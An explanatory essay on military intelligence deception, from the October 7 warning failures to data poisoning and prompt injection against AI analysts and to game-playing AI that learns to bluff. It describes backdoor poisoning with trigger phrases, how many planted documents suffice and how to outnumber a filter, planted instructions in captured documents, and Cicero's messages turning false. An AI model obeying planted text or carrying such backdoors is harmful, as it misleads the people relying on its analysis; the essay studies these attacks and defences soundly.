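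Most of what is known comes from the agencies that failed. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their main inquiries in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, published a summary of its own in March. A panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 military inquiries and in November named six main causes, Lappin reported. Another retired general, Roni Numa, led a review of how the army had handled the attack plan. Israel still had no independent state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack, according to *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026).

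Israeli intelligence obtained a conceptual version of Hamas's attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall, in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony to Numa's panel that most senior officers took the document as a guide to the force Hamas hoped to build, and that some who read it in the last year did not know of the earlier version. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, learned of the plan only after the war began. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the army's worst-case scenario was about 70 infiltrators at two places.

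Israel believed that Hamas felt deterred and wanted calm, and Hamas did what it could to reinforce that belief. The IDF inquiry described a strategic deception that lasted years, an operational one before the October 2023 attack and a tactical one during the last night. In the Shin Bet's account, Israel also expected any major attack to come on several fronts at once. It had few spies in Gaza after Hamas uncovered an Israeli operation there in 2018, so it relied more on technical channels.

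Those channels did produce warnings. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, Hamas activated 45 Israeli SIM cards in stages, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Shin Bet officers discounted the activations because Hamas had activated about as many cards at the same time the year before. An intelligence summary quoted by JNS called the activity "not unusual". At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet did alert other agencies that the phones, together with other signs, might point to an attack. At 4:30 its chief briefed his deputies, and a team went south, but it was far too small.

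The previous year's activation, which the analysts used as their example of a harmless drill, may have been preparation for a real attack. According to Zitun, Hamas had first meant to attack during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022 and then put it off. Ynetnews puts the first planned date in the spring of 2022 instead, so this is only a possibility. Either way, a detector that compared October 2023 with October 2022 would have reached the same conclusion as the officers did.

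The IDF inquiry counted five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and unusual activity among Hamas's rocket forces. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something like it had happened before. They also reasoned that all the signs together could mean Hamas was bracing itself, because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders.

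An example with invented numbers shows how much that explanation mattered. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 per cent and each sign was twice as likely before an attack as otherwise. Five independent signs would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to 24 per cent. If all five came from one innocent cause, they would count as one sign and raise it to only 2 per cent. The calculation is the same as for Calais, but here the mistake was to treat separate warnings as repetitions.

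The officers had reason to distrust innocent explanations. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then a senior operations officer, had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if Israel mistook Hamas's preparations for an exercise or for precautions against an Israeli strike. By October 2023 he led Southern Command. Zitun cites the journalist Ronen Bergman's report that Finkelman gave those same two explanations in a telephone assessment at 3 a.m.

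Conditioning had also worked along the fence. All summer, crowds organised by Hamas had rioted there on Fridays, and Israeli officials later determined that the riots had covered the placing of explosives along the barrier. On Friday 6 October the border was so quiet that an intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Commanders took the quiet as good news, although it broke sharply with the summer's pattern. A detector set to flag only increases in activity would have missed it too.

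Nobody saw all the evidence at once. Some officers got only part of it because the agencies feared that any visible alert would show Hamas which of its communications they could hear. The air force commander got no briefing. The IDF investigators concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources, and that a single authority with all the evidence would probably have issued an alert. Halevi and Finkelman left the 671 soldiers on the Gaza border at routine readiness, and 157 of them died.

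The evidence does not support a claim in the IDF inquiry that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". Turgeman's panel found that the attack "did not emerge from an information vacuum", i24NEWS reported. Days or weeks beforehand, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had emailed senior officers to warn that Hamas had rehearsed the plan. "It is no longer a plan only on paper", wrote the sergeant, identified only as V, in an email reprinted by IDA, an American defence research institute. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the officer firmly rejected the possibility.

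The inquiries disagree about why the estimate was wrong. According to *Failure in handling intelligence* (Shoval, 2025), the Shin Bet insisted that it had found no underestimation of the enemy, and said "On the contrary". Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and a preference for technology over cultural understanding, and thinks that Israel repeated the errors of 1973. The Shin Bet planned for 70 infiltrators and met 5,000, so it had plainly underestimated either Hamas's hostility or its ability. The IDF found that its own analysts had concentrated on what Hamas intended and neglected what it could do.

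### Claims that AI caused the failure

Two former senior commanders told the Washington Post that Israel's focus on AI had contributed significantly to its intelligence failure in October 2023, according to Misbar's (2025) summary of the newspaper's investigation. A single source in the investigation said that 60 per cent of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs by then, double the share of a decade before. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024) repeats a more specific charge from the same investigation, that the unit had lost a culture in which junior analysts could easily take a concern to top commanders.

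The political scientist Ofira Seliktar argued in the journal *Orbis* that AI had a blind spot for Palestinian Islamic jihadism, according to Religion Watch's *Israel, Hamas, and AI's religion problem?* (2024). Numa gave this some support in July 2026, when he said he was shocked to find serious people in the units who believed that speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)). His remark deserves weight because he had seen the evidence, but he was describing what some people believed and did not say that the software had mistranslated or discarded a warning.

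The inquiries established errors at other points. Collectors found the plan, but officers who read it thought it unrealistic. Officers also saw the SIM cards and thought them routine. V's warning reached senior officers, which suggests that junior analysts could still be heard, at least in this case. Where collection did fail, the cause was a policy. Unit 8200 tracked Hamas's leaders but not lower-ranking commanders, so it did not collect signals from hundreds of phones and radios that came on that night, and no software could have analysed them.

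An opinion article, Ynetnews' *October 7 failure*, accordingly blames the high command and an outdated security concept and defends the technology. That defence may be too generous, because an organisation that hires engineers in place of Arabic specialists has fewer people who might have read the plan as V did, and this sort of harm leaves no faulty output for an investigator to find. The Shin Bet also left its classified findings on intelligence tools out of the published version. The indirect effect is plausible but unproven, and proving it would require records of what the automated systems flagged, translated or ranked in those weeks, and what analysts did with the results.

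### Looking for the deception

Counter-deception means detecting a deception and limiting or exploiting it. The best-known aid is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA officer Richards Heuer. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then checks each item of evidence against each explanation. Items that fit every explanation are set aside because they do not help distinguish between the explanations. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst asks which few items the result depends on, and what would follow if they were false.

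For Israel in early October 1973, part of the table would look like this.

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and bridging equipment at the canal | Fits | Fits |
| Reservists called up, some then released | Fits | Fits |
| Soviet families flown out | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Egypt has no long-range bombers | Fits | Fits only if the Conception is out of date |

Israel gave most of its attention to the first two rows, which have no value as evidence. The decision depends on the last two, and the fourth relies on documents that were several years old.

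ACH is weak against a competent deceiver, because even an analyst who fills in the table honestly will count planted evidence against the true explanation. The usual remedy is to add deception as a separate hypothesis. But almost any evidence is consistent with the enemy faking it, so little will usually count against that hypothesis, and it may rank first by default. The analyst has to make it specific by naming the channel the enemy would need to control and what else the analyst would see if the enemy controlled it.

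Searching for incongruities relies on an idea Whaley developed later in his career, that a deceiver cannot copy reality perfectly and so leaves at least one detail that does not belong. Rommel noticed such a detail in 1944, when he saw that Patton's area was much easier to photograph than the rest of southern England. But honest reports contain odd details too. If five of 1,000 daily reports are plants, and the search catches four of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest reports, it produces about 24 flags, of which four are plants. Software can do the searching, but somebody still has to investigate every flag.

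In the 1980 collection, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin took a different approach, arguing that strategic deceptions are too unusual to analyze statistically. He wanted people gifted with empathy to judge whether the evidence makes a credible story. A drawback is that deception planners work hard to make their stories credible, while real military preparations are often muddled.

Intelligence staffs would probably benefit from rating how likely each source is to be under enemy control. NATO forces grade a source's reliability from A to F and a report's credibility from 1 to 6, but a deceiver deliberately feeds a controlled source accurate information so that it will be graded as reliable. Suppose that an honest agent is right about minor matters 75 per cent of the time, and a controlled one, fed by people who know the answers, is right 90 per cent of the time. Ten correct reports in a row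 on such matters raise the odds that an agent is controlled by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, so an analyst who began with a 10 per cent suspicion should now have one of 41 per cent. If a controlled agent always names the false target, then once the analyst's suspicion passes one-third, the agent's report makes the target he names less likely.

The better test is whether the source has ever given the analyst information that hurt the enemy, early enough to be used. Garbo's truthful warning of the Normandy landings failed this test because it arrived too late. Marwan's last warning is harder to judge. On the night before the 1973 attack, he told the head of Mossad that war would start the next day, which gave Israel some hours to begin mobilising. But he said it would start at sunset, and it started at two in the afternoon. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent. Most historians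 disagree, partly because the documents Marwan had handed over were so damaging to Egypt.

Experiments on these methods are few and discouraging. Daniel and colleagues' volume reported, from Heuer's review of psychological research, that people warned about deception still favour their first hypothesis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami later gave a probability problem to fifty intelligence analysts, half of whom had just trained in ACH and used it. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent. An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced the tendency to favour one's first view, but only among people with no professional experience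 of analysis.

None of these experiments included an enemy planting evidence, so they test the reasoning but not how it holds up against deception. The closest thing to a field trial took place in Israel in the weeks before 7 October, when the army set up red teams, groups whose job is to attack the prevailing view, to question whether Hamas really felt deterred. At the end of September they reported back and largely agreed that it did. They were working from the same assumptions and presumably much the same evidence as the analysts they were checking, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

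Tests suggest that language models share some of the human weakness. Jian Xie and colleagues gave models passages that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A single coherent false passage often changed a model's answer. When the passages disagreed with one another, the models tended to favor whatever matched their training, which is consistent with Magruder's principle. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found that models judging conflicting web pages relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references. Both teams tested models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The tests also used general-knowledge questions and included no enemy adapting to the answers.

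Software has one clear advantage here in record-keeping. It can record where every report came from, detect that five of them share an origin, and recalculate the estimate as if any one source were under enemy control. A staff could run that check on each important conclusion in minutes. The check works only if the reports arrive with their origins attached, and intelligence agencies often remove this information to protect their sources.

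## Corrupted data and planted text in AI analysis

The double agents in wartime Britain sent false reports to German analysts who had been trained elsewhere. An opponent who wants to mislead an AI analyst can also send it false reports, but he may be able to influence its training as well. Both are forms of data poisoning, which means planting false material in the data that a model learns from or consults. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's code.

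Suppose an intelligence staff asks a language model where an enemy armoured brigade is and what it is preparing to do. The enemy could have influenced the answer through the model's training data. Developers train language models to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may contribute to a future model. A planted page may have no effect. If it does, the effect appears months later and reaches every user until the developers retrain the model.

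He could also reach it through a reference database. Many working systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and paste them into the model's input. A false entry about the brigade takes effect as soon as somebody asks about the brigade, and stops when somebody deletes the entry. Research agents, which plan their own searches and write a report, also search the live web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured how much they rely on pages written by the public. Across 176 questions, sites with such pages supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the web addresses that open-source agents retrieved, and 12.1 per cent of the citations in commercial systems.

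The last route is text in a captured or intercepted document. A language model receives its user's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and it is mostly training that makes it follow the instructions and treat the document as material to analyze. The model may therefore obey a sentence in the document that tells it, for example, to leave the brigade out of its summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with hidden text on a web page that Microsoft's Bing chatbot read. A human analyst would find such a sentence very odd, but someone who reads only the summary never sees it.

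### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer than small ones. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

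Planting 100 poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The result is strong evidence about how many poisoned documents an attack needs, but much weaker evidence that the attack would work for deception. A staff would notice gibberish at once, whereas a useful lie has to be specific and leave the model's other answers intact. The deceiver must also get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In 2024 Yiming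 Zhang and colleagues shifted models' factual claims and preferences without any trigger, which is closer to what a deceiver wants, but they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the army researchers Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell describe how an enemy could deceive an image recognition model by painting red stars on armoured vehicles that he knows are under surveillance. A model trained on the photographs learns to identify armoured vehicles by their red stars. In war, the enemy removes the stars and might even paint them on civilian vehicles. He would have to keep the stars on nearly all his armoured vehicles for as long as the photographs were being collected, since a model also trained on photographs of plain ones would have to learn other features.

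### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence models through the open web is a pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network. Its sites republish Russian state media and friendly Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attracted so few human readers, the group suspected that their main audience was software. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that material from the network has got into several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers or search tools may pick it up.

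Two groups tested in 2025 whether chatbots repeat the network's false stories. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, put 15 of these stories to ten chatbots, each as a neutral question, a leading question and a request to write disinformation. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false story. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues then examined 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited the network, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed.

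Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was pushing, and a third of its prompts asked for propaganda, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Alyukov and colleagues found that citations of the network clustered on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered, which they call data voids. They concluded that the chatbots cited the network because they had few other sources, and that there was little sign of successful grooming. Neither test could show that false stories had entered a model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web while answering.

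Data voids are common in war, when the only detailed account of a village or a minor unit may come from the side that holds it. An intelligence staff would therefore do better to check how its software performs on questions with few sources than to rely on its average performance across many topics.

### One false document among true ones

*DRNOISE* (2026), by a team from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, presents 100 research tasks based on fictional business records. In each task, two separate chains of documents, such as delivery logs and certificates, lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. The team then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright, and changed nothing else.

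| Model | Right answers without the false document | Right answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

In every run with the false document, GPT-5.4 found both that document and at least one true record. But it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete chain of evidence in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the team put all the records into its input, it got 91 tasks right despite the false document. The model could weigh the evidence when it had all of it, but it usually stopped searching once it found an answer.

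This weakness matters for intelligence work because the evidence for an enemy's real plan is nearly always indirect and scattered. Jones's lemma assumes that the target consults his independent channels, but here two true chains remained available and did little to protect the models. MI5 would not have needed to split its story between agents to deceive them. The lie often worked even when it came from a weak source. Among tasks that GPT-5.4 could otherwise solve, it adopted the false answer 83 per cent of the time from an official audit report, 84 per cent from a trade magazine and 54 per cent from an anonymous forum post.

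Splitting a story into true fragments can also lead models to unsupported conclusions. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used real Twitter posts from six news events. Their software arranged true fragments to suggest a rumour without stating it. One sequence placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had been the first victim. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of 14 models accepted the unsupported claim more than 65 per cent of the time. Some of the rumours may have been true, so the experiment measures unsupported belief, not false belief.

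Extra reviewers helped little in tests by Hu and colleagues. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent whether five copies of a model read the same posts and voted or another model reviewed their reports. Because all five voters read the same source, treating their votes as independent is the same mistake as counting five linked agents separately.

Models often fail to use knowledge they have. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents by planting one misleading document at a time in their search results. The researchers used only documents that five models, including three that powered the agents, had all judged misleading when asked to check them. Even so, the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from zero to 54.7 per cent on average.

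Other work is more reassuring about the open web. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work by Li and colleagues, who found that current agents cross-check sources and often dilute the influence of a single planted page. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could place an entry in the results of every search. The survey also describes an experiment in which a single unreliable website misled some agents in up to 90.5 per cent of cases. False information is probably most dangerous when true answers are rare or indirect, or when the deceiver can plant it in the results of each search. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, and nobody has published the same tests on a military system.

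### Data as a military target

In November 2026 Sam Bresnick and Probasco argued that AI analysis of very large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilians who use data. If a headquarters bases its decisions on such analysis, an enemy can influence those decisions by changing the data, much of which civilians also use.

Merchant ships and many warships broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and public websites collect the signals. In June 2021 these websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing up to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a webcam showed both in port at Odesa. Investigators later found false tracks for nearly a hundred warships, and nobody has publicly proved who made them. Software trained on those records to recognise normal naval movements would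 learn from movements that never happened.

Unlike older sabotage such as contaminating fuel, which soon stops an engine, data poisoning may cause harm much later and to somebody else. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* describes this as a new difficulty for lawyers. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and their software may rely on the same corrupted source, in which case the analysts' own knowledge is no check on the software.

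Data corruption has drawbacks as a strategy. An army that falsifies public records has to keep a clean copy for itself, and the false data may still reach its allies and its own commercial software. The evidence so far is also mostly about intentions. Chinese doctrine includes planting corrupted examples in an enemy's data, and in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a U.S. Army lawyer, urges the United States to do the same. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns of poisoned models behind defence analysis but concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

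### Patton's army as poisoned data

Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell compare poisoning with the invented army of 1944, treating the false army as the poisoned data, German analysis as the model, and the German judgement of where to defend as the output.

The comparison works well for a reference database. German intelligence included the invented divisions in its running count of Allied divisions, and every later report looked more credible because it matched the file. The comparison is looser for training data, because the invented army gave the Germans false evidence but did not change how they reasoned from evidence. Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war are closer, because Israeli analysts learned from them what a harmless mobilisation looked like and then applied that lesson to the real one.

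The British also had more control over their deception than people who plant documents on the web. They could read German assessments and adjust the next message within days. People who plant documents rarely learn whether a developer collected them, which model was trained on them or how that model now behaves. They also can't choose when the deception takes effect, and Fortitude depended on timing. They can't choose their target either. The British aimed at Hitler and his staff, while a poisoned public model would mislead anyone who asked, including the deceivers' allies.

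The Germans could also have abandoned their belief in a day, given one convincing photograph. A model's learning is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can simply find and delete one false lesson. The effects of poisoned training data are therefore harder to direct and to undo than those of the invented army. A planner who needs a particular general to take a specific action on a given day would do better with planted evidence.

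### The person reading the output

All these methods fail if the reader catches the error, so automation bias matters. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, every professional airline pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, even though other instruments contradicted the warning.

Studies closer to government have had more mixed results. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm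 no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. This is mildly reassuring, but officials who trust algorithms only as much as experts can still be misled by a corrupted algorithm. The civil servants had also just been through a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them warier.

Published experiments on soldiers are scarce, so the evidence comes mostly from operations. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Later reviews criticised training that had encouraged crews to trust the software. +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army let officers adopt its Lavender system's target lists in Gaza without a thorough check. The blog Programmable Mutter quotes one of the magazine's sources as saying that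 staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The army disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Speed makes corrupted data and planted text harder to catch. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how the tools affect their users' judgement. A human reviewer needs time and the original records. One who has only the summary is in the same position as Hu and colleagues' reviewing model, which saw the same material as the analysts it was checking.

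### Making a commander distrust a sound system

A deceiver can also gain by making the enemy doubt software that works. Conti counts hesitation, paralysis and a return to slower human methods among the benefits of poisoning.

Making a commander distrust his software could help an enemy more than the poisoning itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software is right in 90 per cent of cases and the commander's unaided staff in 70 per cent. An enemy who corrupts 1 per cent of the software's answers lowers its accuracy to 89.1 per cent. If the commander learns of the corruption and switches the software off, accuracy falls to 70 per cent, a loss about twenty times as large. He should keep the software until the enemy has corrupted more than 22 per cent of its answers, because 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7.

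An enemy able to corrupt 1 per cent of the software's answers would not choose them at random. He would pick the few on which a battle depends, and the software's average accuracy is no guide to its reliability on those. The sensible response is to keep using the software for routine work and demand independent evidence for the decisive cases. Commanders have to identify those cases before a crisis, because once it begins they will trust either all of the software's answers or none.

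Intelligence services have wrongly distrusted genuine sources even without software involved. After the Soviet officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the United States in 1961, he warned that later defectors would be Soviet plants. When Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964, the CIA suspected him and locked him up for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine. Golitsyn probably believed his own warning, so the damage may have been unintentional. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, misled its victims deliberately. It showed operators recordings of normal readings while the machines failed. An American participant told the journalist David Sanger that the designers wanted the Iranians to blame their own incompetence.

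### Defences

Hershkovitz mainly emphasizes provenance, a record of where data came from and how it entered the system. Analysts can use this record to recheck an estimate without a suspect source, but not to establish that the data is true. Even a perfect record proving that a photograph came from the army's own drone would not show whether the tanks in it were real or inflatable decoys. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that military AI platforms are only as good as their inputs and calls for ground truth.

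Anomaly checks can remove some of the poisoned data. If a filter caught 60 per cent of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 would remain, and the attack did not work with that number. But an attacker who knew the filter's catch rate could plant 625 documents, leaving 250 after filtering. Checks are also less effective against poison that resembles ordinary text, and Conti suggests adding small distortions gradually, as the Germans did to jam British radar in 1942.

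Another check is to ask what a document would lead its reader to believe. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised about 99 per cent of fabricated evidence as supporting the false claim it was written to support. Honest reports also support conclusions, so this check can only flag documents for closer review.

Telling a model to verify what it reads helps, within limits. A general instruction raised GPT-5.4's score on the DRNoise tasks from 12 to 28 out of 100 in the team's comparison run. Detailed instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, but the team already knew what kind of lie to expect when it wrote them. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim, and it improved models' accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. The same rule would do badly on the DRNoise tasks, where the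 only direct statement is the lie and the truth has to be inferred. An analyst has to question both conclusions that nobody stated and statements that nothing supports, and no simple rule covers both.

Planted instructions have a more promising remedy, which is to keep untrusted text apart from anything that can act. Google DeepMind researchers published a design called CaMeL in 2025. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns only the requested items. The system completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, against 84 per cent without the protection. Weaker defences include training a model to ignore suspicious sentences or filtering them out. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of these weaker kinds in 2025 and beat most of them more than 90 per cent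 of the time. Even perfect separation would only stop the system from following instructions planted in a document, which could still contain false information, such as the wrong location for a brigade.

### How hard a closed military system is to poison

An army can train its recognition software on its own pictures, on a classified network, with vetted staff. An outsider trying to poison the software would not know what data the army used and would get no feedback, and the next update might undo the damage. Conti himself thinks a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the surest way to poison the software, but the hardest and riskiest. These obstacles are a good argument against the more dramatic scenarios, such as a hidden trigger that blinds an enemy's targeting system on the first day of a war.

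This argument is weaker for the headquarters as a whole. The language models in Maven came from commercial companies, which train on text from the public web, and Conti says that American military systems also rely on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. Secrecy protects data from intruders, but much of what an intelligence database contains comes from the enemy through normal collection. The enemy parks the vehicles that drones photograph and writes the messages that the army intercepts. An army can keep such material out of training until somebody has checked it, but it still has to read it, so planted evidence will probably remain easier to get into a closed system than poisoned training data.

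## How AI systems learn and plan deception

An AI system can help an army deceive without intending to. In many contests the best strategy includes some false signals, so a program that searches only for the best strategy will find them.

Poker shows why. Suppose there is a pot of size *P* on the table and one player knows whether his hand will win. He may bet an amount *B*. His opponent can call, which means matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot. If a share *x* of the bets are bluffs, calling wins *P* + *B* with probability *x* and loses *B* with probability 1 − *x*. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when *x*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *x*)*B*, which gives

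*x* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

In poker, when the bet equals the pot, a third of the bets should be bluffs. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time, so strong hands earn only the pot. If he bluffs more often, the opponent can call every time, and the bluffs lose money. Suppose the bettor holds a winning hand half the time and both the pot and the bet are 1. Against a sensible opponent, he earns an average of 0.5 a hand if he either never bluffs or bluffs with every losing hand. If he bluffs with half of his losing hands, he earns 0.75, even if the opponent knows exactly how often he bluffs.

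This is ambiguity deception, because the opponent is unsure but believes nothing false. Under the formula, larger bets also support more bluffing. The right share of bluffs is a quarter when the bet is half the pot and two fifths when it is twice the pot. An army that masses on a border to make its neighbour withdraw is making the same kind of bet. The more the neighbour would lose by standing firm against a real attack, the more of these threats can be empty.

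A similar calculation applies to choosing where to attack. The earlier rule, that an attacker with *n* equally credible sites succeeds with probability 1 − 1/*n*, covers only sites of equal value. If there are two sites and success at one is worth three times as much as at the other, the attacker should strike the more valuable site only one time in four, because the defender's best strategy is to guard it three times in four. The Allies' choice of Normandy over Calais partly follows this logic, although they chose once and deliberately, not at random.

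### Learning to bluff by self-play

Programs can learn such strategies through self-play, in which a program plays a great many games against copies of itself and the programmers supply only the rules and the score. A neural network gives each legal move a probability, and training raises the probability of moves that led to wins. Suppose the network never bluffs at first in the poker game. The copy learns to fold to every bet, so an occasional random bluff wins the pot, and training makes bluffs more common. Once bluffs exceed a third of all bets, the copy gains by calling bets, and training makes bluffs rarer again.

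Researchers often define deception in machines by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's and the receiver's response to that belief benefits the sender. This definition does not depend on whether the machine intends anything.

In self-play, the two copies can cycle through strategies in response to each other without settling. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by penalising a player for straying from a reference strategy. Once play settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. They illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Starting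 from a reference that showed heads 99.9 per cent of the time, play first settled with one player showing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 26 per cent. Repeating the process leads to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In this game, the equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time.

Poker programs passed the best human players first. In 2017 Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. Its method relied on considering the hands an opponent might hold, and there are only 1,326 of them.

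Stratego is far larger, with more than 10³³ possible starting arrangements. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Perolat and colleagues' program, DeepNash, played 50 ranked games against people on the main online Stratego site in April 2022 and won 42, which put it third in the site's rankings. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes DeepNash's habit of leaving certain pieces unmoved so that the opponent could not tell their rank. The program had learned only which moves tended to win, and made no explicit estimate of what the opponent believed.

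*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program trained for a few thousand dollars. One network proposes moves and another, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples several likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against each and adjusts its choice. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had time to study its play between games, was paid extra for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. A program with a predictable pattern of bluffs should have done worse under those conditions. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

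Programs have since beaten top players at other games with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program called Obscuro beat the game's top-ranked player 16–4. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game with hidden territory. The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, learning only from wins and losses, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

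### Whether Cicero kept its promises

Unlike these games, Diplomacy involves talking. Seven players representing the European powers before the First World War negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their word. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, presented Cicero, a program that plays the game, negotiating in ordinary English. In an online league it scored more than twice the human average.

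Meta emphasised its efforts to make its Cicero program honest. Cicero first chooses its intended moves, and a language model then writes messages that fit them. A message that matches the plan when Cicero sends it can become false later, because the program plans again and is not bound by its earlier messages.

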